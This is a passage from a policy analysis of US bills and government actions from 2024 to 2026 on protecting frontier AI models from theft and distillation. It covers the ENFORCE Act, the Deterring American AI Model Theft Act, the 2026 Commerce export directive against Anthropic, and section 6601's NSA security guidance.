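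Other precautions against weight theft also work poorly for designs. Larch can keep nearly all its engineers away from the weights file and still function, but engineers can't build chips or train models without reading the designs. Requiring two people to approve every document someone opens would halt the work. Larch could restrict each engineer to the projects they work on. It could also check more carefully for unusual copying and for undisclosed jobs elsewhere, a check Ding might well have failed.

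The conviction may deter other engineers, particularly those who want to stay in the United States, but it did not require Google or anyone else to improve security.

### The Select Committee's hearings and the second report

In June 2025 Moolenaar's committee held its own hearing on AI competition with China. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, asked mainly for tighter controls on advanced chips and more government testing of powerful models. The committee had recommended security standards for companies like Anthropic two months earlier, but chips again received more attention than the developers' own security.

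Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi did follow up one of their DeepSeek recommendations that month by introducing the No Adversarial AI Act to keep Chinese models out of federal agencies. Such a ban protects the government's data from DeepSeek but not OpenAI's models.

The committee returned to espionage exactly a year after Clark's appearance. Witnesses including David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said decades of technology theft had strengthened China, according to Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*. Others warned against broad measures aimed at China. Their warning was worth heeding because a developer could easily respond to the Ding case by distrusting every engineer with Chinese relatives. It would lose good staff and still miss a thief from anywhere else, whereas limits on who can copy the weights apply to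 everyone.

In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Their testimony put some of the blame on the government, which earlier hearings had mostly not done. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, went further and argued that Washington should treat the security of frontier developers as its own responsibility rather than as a private business decision. They addressed their proposals to the president, who can act faster than Congress but whose actions a successor can undo.

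The House's claims about distillation broadened after 2025, when the Select Committee accused one company of it. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner concluded that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rested on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms were helping to supply the training data. They recommended sharing more information about threats, strengthening defences and punishing illicit extraction.

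Some of the largest American technology companies disagreed with the direction of the debate. That July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had published a letter urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised data collection. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed it. The signatories described distillation as an essential and very common technique, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves U.S. Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Developers do routinely distil their own models into smaller ones. Both sides also had a commercial interest in the debate, since the signatories benefit when many companies build AI and OpenAI and Anthropic benefit when few can.

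## Bills to stop foreign acquisition of American models

Before Congress began debating distillation, some members worried that an American company might sell a powerful model to China and that the government might have no clear power to stop it. Between 2024 and 2026, members introduced bills to restrict trade in models and to punish foreign companies that copied them. None of these bills would have required developers to protect their model weights better.

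### Whether a model counts as an export

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. By 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security was using them to keep advanced chips out of China. Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the bureau lacked "the clear legal authority" to do the same for AI systems, according to WTTL's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee*.

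The word "clear" mattered because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 did not mention AI models. The act already covered software and technology, and model weights could plausibly count as either, but a company fighting a licence requirement could have argued that they counted as neither.

To settle the question, McCaul introduced the *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act*, or ENFORCE Act, on 8 May 2024 with John Moolenaar, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Susan Wild, a Pennsylvania Democrat. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024), it would have let the bureau require licences for exporting "covered AI systems" and other emerging technologies that affect national security. The committee stressed that the bill only gave the bureau new powers, so officials could design controls that did not needlessly harm American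 innovation. The bill would therefore not have controlled any models until the bureau used those powers.

The bill would also have updated a reference in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president block trade and freeze property during a declared emergency. The act exempts "informational materials" from these powers unless export control law covers them, but it still referred to an export statute that Congress had replaced. The update mattered because a company could argue that model weights, which are a file of numbers, are informational materials.

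The committee approved the ENFORCE Act by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May, two weeks after McCaul introduced it. The bill had seven Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors. AIP's *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports (ENFORCE) Act* lists no action after the committee vote, and the bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### What a licence can stop

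If a Chinese company offered Larch, the imaginary developer, $200 million for a copy of its weights, a licence rule would require Larch to apply to the bureau, which would almost certainly refuse. The rule would probably not stop theft, because a hacker already committing several federal crimes from another country would not apply for a licence and is unlikely to be deterred by one more criminal charge.

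A licence rule would be somewhat more useful against an insider. If one of Larch's engineers took the file to Beijing, prosecutors could charge the engineer with illegal export without having to prove that Larch had taken reasonable care to keep the file secret. The rule could also affect where Larch keeps its weights, because a developer may want to copy its model to data centres in other countries to serve customers there quickly, and might need a licence to do so.

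However, lawful sales of the most advanced closed models were probably never the main danger. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights and sell access, so a rule on exporting weights would not obviously apply to their foreign customers.

In January 2025, the Commerce Department placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control as part of a rule mostly about chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it was withdrawing the rule.

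The same administration used export controls much more forcefully in June 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter barring it from letting foreigners in any country use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). As worded, the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The Chinese news site ifeng, relaying a Bloomberg report, says Lutnick cited a law on civilian technology that an adversary's military might use for intelligence, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic suspended both models for all its customers on 12 June. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review of its security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

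*Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026) calls the export controls "unprecedented". The controls suggest that Commerce no longer thinks it needs the ENFORCE Act to control a model, or even to control who may use one. A law would still help, because Congress could define which models need a licence and on what grounds officials may refuse one. Under the directive, Anthropic had to shut off two products at once and wait 18 days. Neither a law nor a directive would stop someone from breaking into a company's servers and stealing a model.

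### Hawley's plan to cut AI ties with China

On 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. The bill would ban, rather than license, imports of AI technology and intellectual property from China and exports to it. It would also bar Americans from doing AI research in China or with Chinese institutions, and from investing in Chinese AI companies. Deliberate violations of the trade bans could bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

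One advantage of a flat ban over a licensing power is that officials cannot decide to leave it unused. But Hawley's bill was so broad that it would cover much ordinary research. An American student who downloaded R1's published weights could be importing Chinese technology. A professor who wrote a paper with a colleague in Shanghai could break the ban on joint research, even if both universities planned to publish everything. An American company that posted a model online would have no practical way to keep people in China from downloading it.

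Researchers who openly work with Chinese colleagues already share their work, so stopping them would do little to protect secrets. It would also cut Americans off from Chinese research after R1 had shown that some of it was useful. Hawley could answer that collaboration teaches Chinese researchers skills that papers don't contain. That is true, but Americans learn from the collaboration too. Hawley's bill was a poor response to model theft because it threatened prison for open collaboration and did nothing to make closed models harder to copy in secret. It does not appear to have advanced in the Senate.

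### The turn to distillation

DeepSeek's R1 also shifted Congress's concern toward distillation, which means training one model on another's answers and requires neither a sale nor a break-in. The House report of April 2025 accused DeepSeek of distilling American models, and a year later most of the new proposals were about distillation.

The developers supplied much of the evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* names the three Chinese companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. At about the same time, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu, OpenAI told the House committee on competition with China that people connected with DeepSeek had developed ways to get around its access restrictions and collect its models' output. Google has also reported large-scale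 attempts.

Anthropic's figures imply an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy, honest customer could easily reach. A developer would therefore struggle to find such a campaign by looking at one account at a time. It would have to notice that thousands of accounts were sending similar questions, paying in similar ways or operating on the same schedule.

If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, 16 million answers collected for distillation would total 16 billion tokens, or about 1% of the text Meta used to train the first LLaMA. A company could not build a frontier model from that alone, but it could use the answers to teach an existing model to write code or reason through problems, which is expensive to do with human experts. Distillation therefore probably helps most when a company is already capable.

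The White House responded on 23 April 2026 with a memo signed by Michael Kratsios, the head of its science and technology office. He wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He promised to share information with developers, help them develop defences and "explore a range of measures" to hold the foreign entities accountable. The next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models* reported that China called the accusations groundless and urged the United States to stop suppressing Chinese technological development.

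By October the US government and several American developers had accused Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba of "systematic" campaigns to copy American models, according to Johnson (2026) in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

It is less clear how much of China's progress is due to distillation. Just Security, which supports sanctions, acknowledges that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular company's work.

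### How the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would work

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* on 15 April, with Moolenaar as co-sponsor. Its official title says that it would prevent foreign adversaries from threatening national security "by extracting key technical features of closed-source, American-owned artificial intelligence models". As introduced, the bill would proceed in stages:

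1. Within 180 days, the Secretary of State would work with other agencies to identify foreign companies that had carried out "model extraction attacks" and foreign dealers who sold them fraudulent accounts.
2. The State Department would publish the attackers' names on a public list.
3. Within 210 days, a committee of several agencies would vote on whether to add certain attackers and dealers to the Commerce Department's Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send American goods, software or technology to anyone on that list.
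4. The president could also freeze the property of attackers and dealers in the United States and ban Americans from doing business with them.

Copying counts as an attack only if it is unauthorised and intended to build or improve another model. The copier must also get around access controls, use false or unauthorised credentials, or break terms of service that specifically prohibit training other models on the answers. Officials could infer the copier's purpose from circumstances such as the number and timing of the questions, the use of coordinated accounts, and whether the activity matched another model's development schedule.

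Because any one of the three conditions is enough, a company could become an attacker without lying to anyone. It would only have to break the developer's terms, and the developer can rewrite those whenever it likes. The sponsors also count any foreign company that carries out an attack as an "entity of concern", even if it comes from a friendly country. Suppose Larch's terms forbid customers to train other models on its answers:

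| What happens | A "model extraction attack"? | Could the bill's penalties apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company opens 5,000 accounts in false names and trains on the answers | Yes | Yes |
| A French start-up does so with one paid account in its own name | Yes | Yes |
| An American start-up does the same | Yes | No, because it is not foreign |
| A Chinese university trains a small model with Larch's permission | No | No |
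| A Chinese hacker copies Larch's weights and runs the model | Probably not | Probably not |

The last row is the most surprising for a bill with "model theft" in its name. The sponsors mention stolen weights in their opening statement of principles, but they define an attack in terms of "querying" a model, which means putting questions to it. A hacker can steal the weights without querying the model, and a thief who only runs Larch's model is not building another one. The government already has other ways to sanction foreign hackers, so this gap may not matter much in practice, but the bill would add little protection against the kind of theft Amodei described to senators in 2023.

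As introduced, the bill requires an Entity List vote only on attacks that take place after officials finish their first assessment. If officials took the full 180 days, the committee would have 30 days of new attacks to consider before its deadline. The bill would not require a vote on anything DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax had done earlier, though the president could still freeze their property and Commerce could still add them to the Entity List under its existing powers.

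The sponsors said the president "may" impose sanctions, so he could also decline to. A sceptic would say that earlier administrations often threatened China over stolen technology and then did very little. Just Security defends the choice, arguing that a threat works better if the president can withdraw it in return for a change in behaviour. That is reasonable, but it depends on Chinese companies believing that the president might carry out the threat. The public list would help a little, because Congress could see whom the government had named and ask why they had not been sanctioned.

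Sanctions would also reach only the companies on the list. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so if one of them distils Larch's model and releases the result, its competitors can download it, and freezing the developer's property would not reverse that. The freeze might also disrupt American businesses whose products rely on the published model under a licence from its developer. Cloud providers would have to check whether their customers were connected to listed companies, and industry groups have already complained about the cost.

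Developers would get help but no new duties. The Commerce Department would set up a confidential channel for them to report attacks voluntarily and publish advice on detecting them. It could not reveal a developer's confidential information without permission. These provisions would not clearly let developers warn one another about attackers, who can quickly move to a competitor after one company bans them. Just Security reports that competition law has made companies nervous about sharing such warnings, and recommends that Congress explicitly allow them to exchange narrow technical details, such as the signs of a fraudulent account network.

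### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April 2026, a week after Huizenga introduced it. At the same session, it voted 43 to 1 to advance a bill that would reward and protect people who report export control violations (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026). The DeepSeek report had recommended such rewards a year earlier. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that the distillation bill would cost $35 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money.

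In June Huizenga offered the whole text as an amendment to the House's defence bill for fiscal 2027. This was a sensible way to seek faster passage, but offering an amendment does not guarantee a House vote on it. The full House does not appear to have passed the measure as a separate bill, and there is no public sign that the Senate has considered it. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to enact the measure.

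The executive branch could have acted without the bill, since it already controls the Entity List. By 15 October it had not listed any company for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). This makes it harder to argue that a lack of legal power was the main obstacle.

### The October bill for voluntary guidance

Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, proposed a milder bill that month, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would direct NIST, the federal measurement agency, to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It would also bring industry and government together to write voluntary standards for using AI to defend critical infrastructure.

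Harrigan told CyberScoop that China was choosing to stay six to 12 months behind because it could "distill and steal" for 5 to 10% of what American companies spend. At that rate, a rival could follow Larch's $100 million model for $5 million to $10 million. He feared that China would save its money until the American market weakened and then overtake it. Harrigan offered no evidence that Chinese companies were holding back on purpose, and American chip controls are a simpler explanation for why they have spent less.

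The most useful part of the bill may be NIST's first task, which would be to define a distillation attack and separate it from the sharing that helps open models improve, as Johnson explains. A technical agency is probably better placed than a congressional committee to make that distinction. It can also revise a voluntary standard more easily than Congress can amend a sanctions law, though developers would not have to follow the guidance.

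### Whether distillation is theft

Supporters of these bills routinely call distillation theft. Huizenga has described extraction attacks as "theft of U.S. intellectual property". Moolenaar says in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* that China is trying to "steal AI models" because it is behind.

"Theft" doesn't describe distillation well. After a rival distils Larch's model, Larch still has the only copy of its weights, and the rival has a model with different weights. Developers routinely distil their own models, and training on a competitor's answers may break a contract but is not usually a crime. Hansen, who wants the government to punish distillation, acknowledges that American law does not explicitly prohibit it. Huizenga's bill would not make it a crime either, since its criminal penalties are for people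 who violate the sanctions.

A rule that treated all unauthorised learning from someone else's output as theft could hurt OpenAI, which faces lawsuits over its own training data, as much as it would hurt DeepSeek.

Still, there are good reasons to treat a large hidden campaign differently from a customer who breaks the rules. The first is deception. A company that opens thousands of accounts under false names, or buys them from dealers, knows the developer would refuse to serve it. It may also be evading rules that keep the model out of certain countries. None of this is true of the French start-up that pays with its own credit card, even if Larch is entitled to close its account.

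The harm also depends on scale. A few thousand answers may help a researcher compare two models, while millions can transfer abilities that cost the developer a fortune to produce. FDD Action (2026), which campaigns for Huizenga's bill, argues that distillation also lets China get around the controls on AI chips. This is partly right, because a distiller can avoid some of the experiments and computing that the original developer paid for, but it still needs chips to train and run its own model.

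Copying also raises a safety concern. Larch may have spent months training its model to refuse requests for help with weapons, but a rival that copies the model's skill at chemistry does not have to copy the refusals.

Private lawsuits are unlikely to be enough. Huxiu notes that prosecutors would struggle to reach suspects overseas under computer crime law. A company suing over trade secrets would have to show how particular answers produced particular abilities in the rival's model, which might be impossible without seeing the rival's training data. A government can use intelligence that Larch doesn't have, and can penalize a company that never appears in an American court.

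Congress could write a law around these differences by requiring both deception and a large volume of questions for any penalty. Huizenga's bill lets officials use volume as evidence of purpose but sets no minimum, and it makes deception only one of three ways to qualify. Requiring both would exclude the French start-up and most academic researchers while still covering the campaigns that Anthropic described. Companies would have an incentive to stay just below any fixed minimum, so the law would have to count linked accounts together.

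Developers have made some progress on their own. In October 2026, Zhou reports, Anthropic said it had cut the amount of extractable reasoning in its models' answers by 90 to 99% and banned tens of thousands of accounts. It had also stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which can be a way to extract a model's reasoning, and had begun charging for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing useful. It said the false alarm rate was below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 1,000 wrongly flagged customers in every million. Anthropic admitted that the measures had reduced its revenue and taken engineering time. It urged other developers and cloud companies to adopt similar measures, because a distiller who can no longer use Claude will look for a model with weaker protection.

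## From the AI Security Playbook bill to section 6601

The bills on exports and distillation targeted foreign buyers and copiers. In June 2025 four members of the House proposed a bill to help American developers defend themselves. It would have required the National Security Agency (NSA) to write an "AI Security Playbook" against model theft. Six months later a much shorter version became law as section 6601 of the annual defence act. By then Congress had dropped the deadlines, a study of a government-run AI project and any mention of model weights. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the NSA had released the required guidance.

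### The AI Security Center

The NSA's AI Security Center, which would have written the playbook, already existed. General Paul Nakasone, the agency's outgoing director, announced it on 28 September 2023, according to Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). An NSA study had identified protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *NSA AI Security Center*. The agency was therefore worried about model theft around the time Dario Amodei raised it in the Senate, well before Congress gave it any instructions on the issue.

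Nakasone wanted the centre to use foreign intelligence to help write best practices for AI security. It would also promote secure AI in national security systems and among defence contractors. But the centre was not established by statute, so a later director could easily have closed it.

On 1 May 2024 Mark Warner and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the *Secure A.I. Act* (2024), which would have given the centre that basis. Much of the bill concerned other things, such as a public database of voluntary reports on AI security and safety incidents. Senator Mark Warner's office (2024) listed three proposed tasks for the centre: running a research test-bed for companies and academics, writing guidance against "counter-AI techniques" and promoting secure adoption of AI. The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee the same day, and LegiScan's *Secure A.I. Act of 2024*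 (2024) shows no further action.

Warner also chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, which writes the intelligence authorization, an annual policy bill for the spy agencies. By early June the Senate's version included the centre, the test-bed and a provision to give qualified researchers access to companies' proprietary models, according to AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024). The final version, which Congress attached to the defence act of December 2024, dropped the test-bed and the researchers' access. Its section 6504 gave the centre the other two tasks in almost the same words that Warner's office had used in May, so the Secure AI Act was very probably the source.

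*FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504* required the NSA director to establish a centre within 90 days, although the centre had already been open for 15 months. Federal News Network's *Here are the key tech workforce provisions in the 2025 intel authorization* (2024) pointed out that it had already started on both of its assigned tasks. The main practical change was that the director could not close the centre for three years, until December 2027, and would have to explain any decision to close it to the intelligence committees at least six months beforehand.

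Section 6504 did not clearly give the centre the job of preventing model theft. It defines counter-AI as techniques for extracting information about an AI system's behaviour or characteristics, or for learning to manipulate it, in order to undermine that system or one connected to it. This fits someone who probes a chatbot until it reveals its training data, but it is a much weaker fit for someone who copies a weights file from a server, because copying the file doesn't require studying the model. The director could add other functions, though, and officials told Federal News Network that they wanted to work with leading AI companies to stop foreign countries from stealing their advances.

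### What the playbook bill would have required

Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), or H.R. 3919, on 11 June 2025. His co-sponsors were John Moolenaar, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had recommended two months earlier, in their report on DeepSeek, that an agency such as the NSA develop security standards for frontier developers. The bill called for strategies and advice, which is weaker than calling for standards, but it was much more specific about what the NSA should study.

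The playbook would have applied to "covered AI technologies", meaning advanced AI that the NSA director decided would pose a grave threat to national security if a capable attacker obtained it. The sponsors' examples were systems that match or exceed human experts in fields such as biological weapons, hacking, persuasion and AI self-improvement. The test was what a model could do, as in the DeepSeek report's proposal for export controls. Chuck Schumer's working group had suggested a similar test in 2024 for deciding when to classify a model. H.R. 3919 would have had far milder consequences for a developer than export controls or classification, because the NSA would only have studied how to protect its model.

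The bill defined "technology theft" broadly, as any unauthorised acquisition, replication or appropriation of covered AI or its components, including weights, architectures and "core algorithmic insights". The methods it covered included hacking, insiders, side-channel attacks (which infer secrets from physical traces such as a chip's power use) and "exploitation of public interfaces", which would cover distillation.

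A definition this broad would be a serious fault in a bill that punished people, but it did less harm in an instruction to study threats, because a developer has to defend against all of them anyway.

The sponsors defined "threat actors" as states and other highly resourced actors capable of such theft, which would have included a large criminal group or a wealthy foreign company. The definition probably would not have covered the private individual whom OpenAI's executives blamed for the 2023 intrusion, although research discussions like those the hacker took could have counted as algorithmic insights.

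The playbook itself had five required parts:

1. Weaknesses in advanced AI data centres and at developers, especially those that are rare or less serious in ordinary computer systems.
2. The components and information that would most help an attacker build similar AI, including know-how about training, running and engineering models.
3. Strategies to detect, prevent and respond to cyber threats.
4. The levels of security, if any, that would need "substantial involvement" by the government in developing or overseeing AI.
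5. An account of what that involvement would look like, including a hypothetical project to build AI in a highly secure government environment.

The second part could have been the most useful to a company. Larch, the imaginary developer, can't guard every document as tightly as its weights file, because its engineers need to read documents to do their work. If the NSA found that a ten-page description of a training method would save a foreign competitor a year, Larch could restrict access to those ten pages and leave thousands of less important ones open to its engineers. An intelligence agency may be better placed than Larch to judge this, since it may know what the competitor is missing.

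The fourth and fifth parts were the most ambitious. RAND had judged that holding off the strongest states would probably take help from the national security agencies, but left open what that help would be and how far the government would have to take over. H.R. 3919 would have required the NSA to consider at least protection for weights, staff vetting and security clearances, access controls, counterintelligence and emergency plans. The China commission had urged Congress in 2024 to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project without explaining how to keep its results secret. The sponsors of H.R. 3919 wanted to know what that secrecy would involve before anyone committed to such a project.

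A study of this kind could have alarmed developers, who might have seen it as preparation for a government takeover. The sponsors, who seem to have expected this, added that nothing in the part on security levels would authorise or require "any regulatory or enforcement action". The words "if any" also show that the bill didn't assume the government needed to be involved.

The NSA director would have had to engage with prominent AI developers and researchers by reviewing companies' safety and security policies, interviewing experts, holding roundtables and visiting the places where companies develop AI. The director would also have had to work with a federally funded research centre that had studied how to protect models from states. The description fits RAND, which runs several such centres. The sponsors exempted this work from the law on federal advisory committees, which generally requires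 open meetings. The exemption was sensible because an engineer is unlikely to describe a company's weak points in public. But only the NSA had a duty to engage, so Larch could have declined a visit.

The director would have had to give the House and Senate intelligence committees a progress report after 90 days and a final report after 270 days. The final report would have needed a public version and could have included a classified annex.

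### The House committee's version and the Senate bill

The bill went to the House Intelligence Committee, which copied nearly all of it into section 411, "AI security playbook", of its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The committee kept the broad definition of theft, the study of a government-run project and the required engagement with developers. It gave the NSA more time, with reports due after 180 days and one year, and told the director to consult other departments, including Commerce and Homeland Security, as appropriate. On 10 September 2025 the committee approved the whole authorization bill by unanimous consent. At that point a fairly demanding playbook had a good chance of becoming law.

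The Senate Intelligence Committee had a different plan for the AI Security Center. Section 607 of its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) would have made the centre set up a research test-bed for work on AI security with frontier companies and researchers. This revived the part of Warner and Tillis's proposal that Congress had dropped a year earlier. Researchers can use a test-bed to test attacks and defences without risking a company's working systems. This might lead to better advice in the long run, but the test-bed would not by itself give developers guidance.

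On 19 November Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced a Senate version of the playbook bill, S. 3202. Both sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. The bill listed "procedures to protect model weights" first among its defensive measures. Young had been one of the four senators behind the 2024 roadmap, which came out eighteen months earlier and did not mention weights or theft.

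The Senate bill differed quite a lot from the House bill, although *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, describes the House bill as companion legislation, a term that usually suggests matching texts. The senators had changed "playbook" to "security guidance", though FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill* still used the earlier term. The senators also removed the study of government involvement and the hypothetical project. According to the text in AGORA's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), the NSA would still have had to engage with developers but would have reviewed only their publicly available documents. Its reports would have been due after 180 and 365 days.

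Kelly and Young added a request for classified material that the NSA could use to brief service providers, which might help the agency warn a cloud company about a current foreign operation without publishing the details. They also extended the guidance to sabotage and to the AI supply chain, which they defined to include models, training data, software frameworks and the computers that run them.

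A plan that deals only with theft misses sabotage, in which an attacker might disable Larch's data centre or corrupt its training data without taking anything. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that had endorsed the House bill, cited research by the company Gladstone AI which found that relatively cheap attacks could disable leading American AI labs for months (MacKenzie, in *New Bill Would Create “AI Security Playbook”*). The drawback of a longer list is that the NSA could write a lot about poisoned data and faulty suppliers and little about who can copy the weights.

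### What became law

Section 6601 became law on 18 December 2025, 29 days after Kelly and Young introduced their bill. Negotiators from the two intelligence committees had agreed on a single intelligence authorization, which Congress included as Division F of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Section 6601 amends section 6504 and adds writing guidance against "technology theft by nation-state adversaries" to the AI Security Center's functions.

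| | H.R. 3919, June 2025 | S. 3202, November 2025 | Section 6601, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Named | Named | Not named |
| Insider threats | Named | Named | Not named |
| Attackers | States and other highly resourced actors | States and other highly resourced actors | States only |
| Study of a government-run project | Required | None | None |
| NSA's engagement with developers | Required | Required | Optional |
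| Reports to Congress | After 90 and 270 days | After 180 and 365 days | None |
| Sabotage and the supply chain | Not named | Named | Named |
| New duties for developers | None | None | None |

The missing reference to weights may not matter much in practice, because guidance on AI theft would naturally cover the file that contains the model, and the NSA is free to include it. But the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) does not define "technology theft", so the agency can decide whether the term covers algorithmic insights or distillation. H.R. 3919 would have required the agency to cover both.

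The omission of insider threats is more worrying. Section 6601 requires strategies against "cyber threats", but a foreign intelligence service that bribes one of Larch's engineers may not need to hack anything. The NSA could deal with bribery elsewhere in the guidance, since it must also identify vulnerabilities to theft by states. However, that part also focuses on cybersecurity, and protecting against insiders mostly means vetting staff, supervising them and limiting who can reach the weights. William Saunders had told senators that hundreds of engineers could have taken OpenAI's best models, so Congress had good reason to mention the problem.

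Limiting the guidance to nation-state adversaries matters more for distillation than for hacking. Defences that stop a leading foreign intelligence service from hacking a lab should also stop most criminals. For distillation, the limit could exclude DeepSeek, which is a company and hard to call a "nation-state adversary" unless the Chinese government directs its work. DeepSeek would easily have counted as a highly resourced actor under H.R. 3919.

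Congress also made the NSA's contact with developers optional. The director "may" collaborate with companies, researchers and other agencies, and may provide computing resources for the work, which is probably all that remains of the Senate's test-bed. The NSA will probably talk to developers anyway, because it is unlikely to write good guidance without doing so. H.R. 3919, though, would have required it to deal with developers directly instead of relying on what companies publish about themselves.

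Without required reports, the intelligence committees have no fixed date on which to ask what the NSA has done, and no missed deadline to complain about. Deadlines don't guarantee results, though. The 2025 intelligence act ordered officials to set up a working group on lessons from the war in Ukraine, and a year later the committees complained that the group did not exist and that repeated questions about it had gone unanswered (Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*).

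Section 6601 improves on the House bill in one respect. Work on the playbook would have ended with a final report, but attackers' methods change quickly. Section 6601 adds the guidance to the duties of a permanent office, so the NSA can update it as often as it likes.

The director must publish the guidance, but the law leaves open who gets it and whether it is classified. The NSA could apparently meet its obligation with a classified document for a few companies whose staff have security clearances. That might be the right way to share details of a foreign hacking operation, but it would not help a developer with no cleared staff, and outsiders could not judge the quality of the advice. Both H.R. 3919 and S. 3202 required a public version of the final report.

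### The missing explanation

The committees never publicly explained why they cut the playbook down. Their joint explanatory statement, which is supposed to set out the result of the negotiations, does not mention section 6601, though it gives detailed instructions about the next section, on the spy agencies' own use of AI. It does refer to "model weights", but in a passage about evaluating AI systems that the agencies might buy.

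The playbook deadlines do not seem to apply, because the negotiators replaced the House provision with a different one. The statement orders the executive branch to follow all "direction" in both committees' earlier reports, and this could be read to include the deadlines, which the House report describes. But "direction" more naturally refers to the separate instructions in those reports, such as orders to brief the committees on particular subjects.

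The negotiators also turned some provisions that they left out of the law into instructions to officials in the joint statement. They did this with the House bill's section on Energy Department employees who travel to risky countries and the Senate bill's section on spying against NASA. They did not do it with the playbook's reports, so they probably dropped those deliberately. The classified annex might contain more, but nobody outside the government can check.

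Section 6601 shares several features with S. 3202, including the phrase "theft or sabotage", the attention to the supply chain and the sequence "identify, protect, detect, respond, and recover", which comes from a widely used cybersecurity framework by the standards agency NIST. The negotiators probably worked from the senators' bill or an earlier draft of it. If so, the study of a government-run project had been dropped before the final talks began.

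The two new reports on AI may have been dropped because of a general dislike of reporting requirements. Both committees' bills that year included sections repealing requirements they no longer considered necessary, so the new reports were easy to give up. The NSA may also have objected to inspecting companies on a timetable, but there is no public evidence that it did.

### Whether voluntary guidance changes anything

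Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, supported the original bill, saying that it "takes the first step toward hardening lab security by putting NSA on the case". His group noted that independent experts thought the United States was years away from being able to protect weights against well-resourced state attackers. If they were right, it made sense to start the research before writing rules, since nobody could yet meet them.

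LaHood's case for the bill was mostly about China. In *Rep. LaHood says new AI bill directs NSA to create 'security playbook'*, he told Fox News that the United States had only a short lead in AI and that DeepSeek had used illegal distillation to steal from American models. He wanted a "protective layer" around American technology. He also said the bill would restrict investment in China, which its text does not do. He may have been thinking of his other proposals.

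Young said the Senate bill would ensure that the NSA had the "tools and direction" to protect American innovation. The bill would have given the agency direction, but there are no new powers or money for the work in S. 3202, H.R. 3919 or section 6601.

The NSA spies on foreign hackers, so it may know which methods they are using against AI companies now and which exist only in conference papers. With that information, which it could not easily buy, Larch could spend its security budget on the attacks it is most likely to face. A small developer without an experienced security team would gain the most.

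But information only helps a company that wants to act on it, and Saunders had described OpenAI as reluctant to slow its researchers down. Suppose Larch's managers believe that moving the weights to an isolated network would delay their next model by three months. An NSA document recommending the move would not shorten that delay, and a competitor that ignored the document would gain three months on Larch. A binding rule would remove much of this problem, at least among American companies, because all of them would have to accept the delay.

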